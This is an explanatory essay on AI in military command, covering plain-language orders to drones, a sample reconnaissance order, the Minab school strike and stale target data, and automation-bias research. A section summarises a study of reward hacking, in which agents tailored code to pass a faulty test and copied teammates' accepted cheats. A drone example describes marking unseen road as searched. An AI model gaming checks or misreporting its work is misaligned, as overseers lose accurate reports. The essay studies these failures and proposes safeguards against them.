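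Priorities help when nobody can foresee the details. In another of Miller's prototypes, commanders set the importance of messages on a crowded radio network. They might give requests for weather information a value of 0.2, but give those from a particular reconnaissance task 0.8. The software applies the most specific rule that fits. If a battalion values a request at 0.7 and the brigade at 0.5, the software can use the average, 0.6, or cap the value at the brigade's 0.5.

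When Miller described these systems, they were proofs of concept, and nobody had yet rigorously tested whether they improved people's performance. In war, the enemy may also do something that no play covers, and an operator in a hurry may then call the closest play and hope that it fits.

### Orders in ordinary language

With language models, soldiers might not have to choose from a fixed list of plays. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, suggest that a soldier could give a swarm of drones an objective, a fuller statement of purpose, and any limits and preferences. The software would reply with an estimate of whether the mission is feasible. They say this requires the soldier and the software to share "contextual reference points". Officers acquire these by studying old battles and rehearsing together, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army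 to build a similar stock of examples as data. Their article is a proposal and reports no trial.

The Pentagon is paying for attempts to build something similar. In January 2026 it offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for uncrewed vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the drone programme behind the prize, wanted people to give commands in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". In one sample order, reported by Breaking Defense (2026), the vehicles hold their position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line.

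Plain language can leave terms undefined. In that sample order, the line is on the map, but "threat" could mean a tank, a lorry that could be carrying soldiers, or a bus full of refugees. A play with an empty box marked "threat" would at least remind the operator to define it. A spoken order has no such prompt, so a language model will supply its own definition, and the operator may not notice.

Nichols began a home experiment in 2023, giving AI agents orders in the style of mission command, and reports failing at it before learning how. Nobody outside checks the results, there is no comparison with other ways of instructing agents, and a bad order only loses Nichols some money. The experiment makes it plausible that agents can work from a stated purpose on a narrow task, but it is weak evidence about what they would do against an enemy. Nichols wants the armed forces to begin with small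 trial units that do intelligence and cyber work but do not use force.

Nichols also gives a good reason to check an agent on the exact task in the order. In tests by the research group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take an expert 30 hours. It then failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. Success at hard work is usually fair evidence that a person can do easier work of the same kind, but it is poor evidence that an agent can.

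A headquarters can combine the two approaches by having a language model turn the commander's spoken order into a known play with its details filled in, which the commander checks before anything moves. This division of labour may already be on trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's part in one project was only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, not to operate the swarm or choose targets. For tasks that no play fits, the commander can ask the agent to explain the order in its own words and describe what it would do in two or three awkward cases. If it gives a wrong answer about the refugee bus, the commander can correct the misunderstanding before it acts, but a right answer is no guarantee because an agent may describe one action and take another.

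### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

No order states everything the person giving it wants. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, explains why with the "Hail Mary", a play from American football. Receivers run as far downfield as they can, and the quarterback throws the ball long. A captain who calls the play does not add that nobody may shoot the opposing players, because the whole team knows this from the rules of football and of ordinary life. Miller calls such unspoken knowledge the "backplane" of an order. It makes short orders possible, and it lets a quarterback who cannot make the throw run with the ball instead.

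Software may lack part of this background, or weigh it differently. Suppose the brigade tells a drone to search a 60-kilometre road by 04:30, and the drone's program counts a stretch as searched once the drone has flown over it. Low cloud covers half the road. The drone flies above the cloud, finishes on time and marks the whole road as searched. It has followed the order as its program defines it, but the brigade now believes the road is empty when half of it was hidden. People do this too, as when an officer fills in an inspection form without inspecting the vehicle, but the officer usually knows the form is false and can worry about the consequences.

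Adding more rules helps up to a point. If the staff define "searched" as "the camera has seen the road surface", they close that gap. They can't anticipate every other gap, and an order that tried to cover them all would take too long to write and read. Stating the purpose helps a capable agent notice when a rule has stopped making sense. Designers can also build some of the background into the machine. Many drones already fly to a set point if they lose contact, and Miller suggests that, before starting, a machine should query any plan likely to destroy it.

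### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pass a check by a method it knows it is not supposed to use, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how this behavior spreads. Each agent received a programming problem and some visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by making the code return the expected wrong answer.

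Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty file, 33% of team members cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After reading that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

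Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a notice that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

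Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. In one experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, against 32% of those who had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

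The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these results do not show that a group of drones would start faking its searches. They are more relevant to agents that draft plans or check data in a headquarters, where each can see which of the others' work has passed. Suppose six agents check bridges for the transport officer, and a program accepts any entry that contains a load limit. If one agent guesses a limit and the program accepts it, the others might start guessing too. Six matching entries would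 then be much weaker evidence than six independent checks. Nichols makes the related point that agents running on the same model can share a hidden flaw and fail together.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes a test hidden from the agents, and making sure that an honest agent's warning reaches the team before the work is accepted. For the bridges, an engineer could secretly include a few whose limits are already known. The officer should also not tell agents that filling in the form is enough.

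### A sample order for a reconnaissance drone

In this invented case, the battalion holds its bridge and a supply convoy is due to start crossing at 06:00. At 02:30 a patrol saw an enemy column at a crossroads 60 kilometres to the east. If the column drives at 20 kilometres an hour, it could reach the bridge at 05:30. The brigade launches an unarmed drone at 03:15 with this order:

| Part | Text of the order |
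|---|---|
| Situation | Our battalion holds the bridge. A supply convoy will cross it between 06:00 and 07:00. At 02:30 about twenty enemy vehicles were at the crossroads, heading west. We think they will take the north road or the south road to the bridge. Refugees may be on both. |
| Purpose | The brigade must decide by 05:00 whether the convoy can cross the river without meeting the enemy column. |
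| End state | By 04:45 the operations officer knows where the column is, which way it is heading, and how old and how certain that information is. |
| Task | Search the north road from the bridge to the crossroads, then the south road on the way back. When you find the column, keep it in view. |
| Priorities | A rough position in time is worth more than an exact one too late. Reporting the position matters more than staying hidden, and staying hidden matters more than an exact count. The brigade accepts losing the drone to get the position, but not to improve the count. |
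| Authority limits | Choose your own speed and path within 3 kilometres of either road and below 500 metres. Friendly artillery may fire outside that corridor, and friendly aircraft fly above it. Do not give tasks to other machines or mark anything as a target. Nothing in the purpose or priorities overrides these limits. |
| Ask first | Ask before leaving the corridor, and when two instructions conflict and the priorities do not settle it. If nobody answers within five minutes, stay inside the corridor and carry on with whatever parts of the order you can. |
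| Stop | Return at once if the operations officer tells you to, or if you cannot fix your own position to within 100 metres. Return when the battery has just enough left to get home, unless you have found the column and have not yet managed to report it. |
| Report | Report the column as soon as you see it, with the place, time, direction, number of vehicles, a picture and how sure you are. Every 20 minutes, report which stretches of road the camera has seen and which it could not see. Report at once anything else that could endanger the convoy, and any part of this order that no longer makes sense. "Not found" is an acceptable result. |

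The staff should also enter the corridor and the height limit into the drone's flight controls, so that both will hold even if a language model misreads the order. The last line of the order lets the drone report that it failed, but Vaid's agents had that option too and many still cheated. Somebody should compare a few of the pictures with the stretches that the drone reports as seen.

### When the situation changes

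At 03:40 the drone is two-thirds of the way along the north road and has seen no military vehicles on it. Its heat camera then picks up a cluster of engines 5 kilometres north of the road, where the river bends towards the crossroads. The vehicles have stopped at the water's edge, and some seem to be carrying sections of a floating bridge.

The enemy may be about to cross the river without using the battalion's bridge. If the column arrived at 03:30, takes an hour to build its own bridge and then drives 40 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, it will reach the convoy's road at 06:30, while the lorries are still crossing.

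Two parts of the order now mislead the drone. The situation paragraph lists only two roads, so a program that relies on it might dismiss the cluster as some other unit. The task sends the drone on to the crossroads and back along the south road. By 04:30 it could truthfully report that it had searched both roads and found no column.

The purpose still guides the drone because it is about whether the convoy will meet the enemy and doesn't mention the roads. If the staff had written "find out whether the roads to the bridge are clear", the correct answer would have been yes, and the brigade might have sent the convoy. The end state helps for the same reason, since it requires the column's location, wherever that is. Under the priorities, the drone should send a rough position now instead of waiting until it has counted the vehicles. The reporting rule covers anything that could endanger the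 convoy, so it applies even if the drone's software is unsure that this is the right column.

The cluster is 2 kilometres outside the corridor, and the drone would see more from closer up. It should still stay inside, because the brigade can tell whether the artillery is about to fire there and the drone cannot. So the drone reports what it has seen, requests permission to leave the corridor, and watches from the edge while it waits. If no answer comes within five minutes, the order is ambiguous, because "Carry on with whatever parts of the order you can" could mean keeping the cluster in view or going on to search the south road. The order's purpose favours staying, at least until the drone has identified the vehicles, but a cautious staff would have written that down.

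Postponing the crossing without telling the drone would do more damage. Suppose that the drone has found nothing by 04:00, when the brigade delays the crossing until the following night. The drone would keep following the whole order, including its purpose, although no decision is now due at 05:00. Its priorities may lead it to risk being shot down for a report that could safely wait. A human scout might hear about the delay over the radio and ask whether the task still stood, but the drone has only the information that somebody sends it. Whoever postpones the convoy therefore needs a list of the machines whose orders depend on it, and each of those orders should include an expiry time.

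## Keeping the data behind a recommendation current: the Minab school strike

Records, like orders, go out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to officials briefed on the US military's early findings, American target data still listed the building as part of the naval base next door.

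### How Maven combines sources and ranks targets

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System. The software grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. Maven can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

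Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target, for a person to confirm. When the user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing them by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch its effects.

Maven also ranks targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that a commander can ask for a list of one type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them while the Americans were planning for Iran.

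Anthropic's language model Claude is one component of Maven. It summarises documents, answers questions in ordinary language and looks for patterns among thousands of detections. Accounts of its role in choosing targets differ. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

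The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the CSIS figures, like Lacey's, measure speed and output, not accuracy.

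### What Maven takes on trust

AI currently helps the military mostly with unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. For fixed sites such as bases, planners rely on lists people have built over decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of these sites. Each site has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep its entry up to date.

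The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation describes a database called MIDB that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the one that planners treat as authoritative.

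Maven can therefore show an old label on a current map. Having 179 sources helps only if somebody compares what they show about the building's use. If the label comes from a single database, then the target list, the map symbol and a language model's summary will all repeat it.

Whether data is kept current also depends on what an agency considered important years earlier. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. In February 2026 the navy suddenly became one of the main targets.

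### A naval building becomes a school

The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. According to The Washington Post, the wall was built in 2015 and the separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

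In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes at the site, according to The Decoder, but in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected its entry. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the finding did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs.

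The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military relied on seven-year-old pictures. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. The pictures' age would then be only part of the explanation, because anyone who compared them with earlier ones should still have had doubts.

The contents of the target record are uncertain. One person told the Washington Post that the record listed the building as a factory and that commanders had approved it for attack. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot. The New York Times reports only that the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the building as a military target.

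### The strike and the number of dead

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. News that bombs were falling on Tehran arrived at about 9:40, and teachers began telephoning parents to collect their children. The exact time of the strike on the school remains unclear. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, but one father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He lost two sons, aged seven and eight.

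Just Security, an American online law and policy journal, estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were present. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Amnesty International (2026) found direct hits on the school and 12 other structures in the compound.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks casualties in recent wars, puts the total at between 157 and 168. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Amnesty International gives 168, including more than 100 children, but could not corroborate the number independently because it could not visit the site. Iranian officials have said at least 175.

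Iranian state media gave the highest of these figures, 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore. But the Associated Press reports that state media counted 168 deaths in total, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars' range is the best documented, since every person counted in its lower figure is named.

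### Checks that did not stop it

American commanders need more than a database entry before they attack a target. Staff nominate the target, lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Nobody has said publicly who approved the school as a target.

Another step, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. Albergotti describes a further review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers notice something odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite pictures. It is also unclear whether anyone requested this comparison.

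Planners were short of time. They added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been freshly vetted. In July, CNN's sources made the more serious allegation that the platform for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, summarising the same CNN report, writes that senior officials had received messages about the outdated intelligence. If these accounts are correct, the system had already flagged the problem, and people who could have delayed the strikes chose not to.

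The Pentagon had also cut staff working on civilian protection. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts there stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists", which record schools, hospitals and other protected places. He also said that the list was already known to be out of date when he worked there. The cuts may therefore have kept the data on Minab from being corrected, but they did not cause the list to become outdated.

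### The unpublished inquiry

The American military assesses the damage from a strike in up to three stages. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages for the Minab strike were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence. One official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage, but another source said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

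The investigator gave findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). On 17 November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum still had to rely on "the available evidence" in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026).

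President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike, although he later said an error caused by old intelligence was possible. Almost everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Some may belong to organisations that could share the blame, which would give them a reason to emphasise others' mistakes.

### Human error, reliance on AI or institutional failure

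In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can and even an internet search might have revealed the school.

The first part of this argument has a strong precedent. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were spread thin. So such an error can happen without modern AI. But the question of what AI could have found at Minab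 is separate from what caused the strike, and people with access to Maven do not seem to have used it to find the school in time.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a longer list of causes that Bloomberg reported in September. Officials familiar with the investigation described old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. "Reliance" could mean that Maven proposed the school or moved it up the target list, and that people accepted the result too readily. It could also mean that Maven made it possible to plan 1,000 strikes for one day, which left analysts too little time to recheck old entries. The second reading could be true even if no AI assessed the school.

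In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that whether AI was involved matters less than the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Crootof writes that the Pentagon then hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but the current leadership eliminated their posts.

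This is the most useful of the three explanations for preventing a similar strike, because it addresses why so many people could miss or pass over the same error. It explains less well how the error began. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, three years before the civilian-protection plan existed, and the entry stayed wrong while the new staff were in their posts. The cuts more likely removed a chance to catch the mistake than caused it.

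The explanations can all be partly true, and the Pentagon probably has most of the records needed to weigh them:

- **The history of the target entry.** This would show when the building joined the list and whether Maven suggested it, ranked it or supplied its coordinates. If planners chose it years ago and Maven only displayed it, AI selection was not the cause.
- **The log of warnings.** This would show who saw the alerts, who bypassed them, and for how many targets.
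- **The review record.** If each reviewer had a minute per target, the pace that Maven made possible would deserve more of the blame. If they had an hour and did not look, it would deserve less.
- **An audit of other first-day targets.** If entries from old plans were wrong as often as those Maven suggested, the database would be the likelier culprit.
- **A replay.** Investigators could give the February version of Maven the data it had then and ask it to check the building. The result would test Albergotti's claim that AI would have caught the error.
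- **The civilian-protection staff's earlier work.** If they had been correcting entries like this one at a good rate before the cuts, Crootof's argument would be stronger.

### More AI for checking

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the inquiry to be published. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a September Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether soldiers or civilians use a building. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

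These changes address the right problem, because software is good at the dull work of comparing thousands of old and new pictures and can search for a school's website at every target on a list. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so the old label will remain for the next user unless a person acts on each flag. If CNN's sources are right, more alerts will help little unless they are also harder to bypass. Nobody has published how many wrong entries the new checks have found or missed.

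Commanders also have a legal reason to want those numbers. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Amnesty International concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that a force that uses AI to help choose targets must also take precautions to ensure that the AI is accurate.

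### Dating, linking and cross-checking each fact

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and who last checked it. Each fact needs its own provenance, because a single date for the whole entry can mislead. If an analyst corrects a building's coordinates in 2025, the entry will look current even though the building's label dates from 2013. An invented example of a better entry for the school might read: "Position: satellite picture, 2025. Use: naval, assumed because the building is inside the base, picture from 2013. Nobody has confirmed the use since." A reviewer reading that entry would have known what to check. The dates also have to appear with the label when Maven puts it on a map or a language model summarises it.

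An expiry date sets when a fact must be checked again. The position of a moving lorry may expire in minutes and a bridge's load limit in a year, or at once if the river floods. A building's location stays the same, but its use can change. Suppose that 2% of the buildings on a target list change use each year. After seven years without checks, about 13% of the labels would be wrong (1 − 0.98⁷). To keep the share of wrong labels below one in 1,000, analysts would have to check each building no more than about 18 days before the strike (0.001 ÷ 0.02 years). The true rate is unknown, and many changes would be from one military use to another, but the calculation shows why a yearly review may not be enough before an attack.

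Expiry should also do more than warn the user. The software could remove an expired target from the strike list until somebody checks it, or until a named commander signs an exception and gives a reason. An exception might be sensible for a missile launcher that is about to fire, but it is much harder to justify for a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade.

The analyst's 2019 note needed a link to the main entry. A program can match notes to targets by location, even if they come from separate tools, and send each note to the officer responsible for the entry. That officer should have to accept or reject the note by a deadline, and the disagreement should stay visible until they do. Some notes will be wrong, and secrecy rules may prevent some users from reading others, but the software could still tell planners that an unresolved objection exists and whom to ask.

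The last precaution is to consult a source that does not draw on the same database. If the database is wrong about 5% of buildings and a separate search misses one in five of those errors, using both leaves 1% wrong. If the search instead relies on a map copied from the database, 5% stay wrong and the staff feel more confident. For Minab, new satellite pictures or the school's website would have been independent sources. Because an enemy could invent a school to protect a depot, a website should prompt a closer look but not settle the matter alone.

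If the published accounts are accurate, each precaution had at least one chance to expose the error:

| Step | What reportedly happened | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | A wall, separate entrances and a play area appeared | An expiry date of two years on the building's use would have forced a check by about 2019 |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded the changes in an unlinked tool | A link would have put the note in front of the officer responsible for the entry |
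| Later reviews | Staff looked at the building but left the entry alone | Provenance would have shown how old the evidence for its military use was |
| Weeks before the war | Planners prepared the target lists | A search outside the database would have found the school's website |
| Shortly before the strike | Senior officers bypassed alerts about old data | A block would have kept the building off the list until somebody checked it or signed for the risk |

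At half an hour per building, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, so it could have spread much of that work over months and left only a last check for the final days. A headquarters with ten analysts and one day could check 200 buildings. It should start with those closest to homes and streets, and tell the commander which of the other 800 nobody has checked. The commander can then postpone those strikes or knowingly accept the risk.

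## Reviewing recommendations and supervising machines in action

Armed forces often respond to objections to AI in targeting by saying that a person approves every strike. In Oliverio's report, witnesses who spoke to Congress on 16 September 2026 doubted that this is enough. The notice for what was apparently the same hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 200 civil society groups and advocates had gone further in June, calling for an immediate halt to the use of AI in military kill chains. They argued that having a "human in the loop" risks merely "rubber-stamping" killing at greater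 speed.

Whether they are right depends on how reviewers behave when a machine gives them an answer. Experiments and two well-documented accidents provide some evidence.

### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to report certain events, the students using it responded to only 59% of them. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events, although the gauges showed them just as clearly to both groups. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed the recommendation.

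Reliable machines encourage people to defer to them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Deferring can still be sensible. If software is right 99 times in 100 and a hurried officer is right 90 times, an officer who overrules it on instinct will usually make things worse. Reviewers help only if they have something the software lacks, such as newer information, knowledge of the commander's plans, or time to look at the evidence again.

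Accounts differ on how much time reviewers get in practice. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected fighter in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably false. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, giving operators more time would not have fixed the main problem, because the commanders had already decided how much error to tolerate.

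Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors examining patients without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments.

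Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, expect the same to happen to commanders, who develop intuition by repeatedly making their own judgments. The findings about doctors and pilots make this plausible, although neither group was commanding troops. An officer who only reviews machine-made plans may stay quick with the software but get worse at noticing a bad plan.

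Finally, a check adds little if it relies on the same source as the mistake. At Minab, staff reviewed the building several times, but its entry stayed wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry about this happening on a larger scale, with many headquarters using similar AI systems and nobody left who sees the situation differently.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The sample was about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds with feedback, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

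Participants then completed ten real rounds, each with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly trained and tested or still in training, and they decided at random whether its advice was right.

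Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI from study, use or the news. It was 20% among those with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

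Some participants who switched were correcting a wrong answer, so the curve shows who was most easily influenced rather than who was most often misled. Experience did seem to improve judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of the 702 people in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages are low partly because they count rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated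 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, before chatbots became common. However, the cadets paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.

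The same study reports that cadets and civilians alike rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This opposite failing is called algorithm aversion. But the figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). If these are the same rounds, they include some in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who kept a correct answer would be counted as having rejected the advice.

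Neither experiment tested whether people overlook what a machine fails to mention. Both made people answer before they saw the advice, which is a remedy for automation bias. Officers who see the machine's recommendation first may be easier to mislead than the cadets were. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The cadets' rate was far lower, so no single figure describes how reviewers behave in every task.

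### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system combined powerful radar with computers that tracked every aircraft nearby. At 10:17, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

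The main official account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and that its transponder, the radio device that identifies an aircraft, was sending a civilian code.

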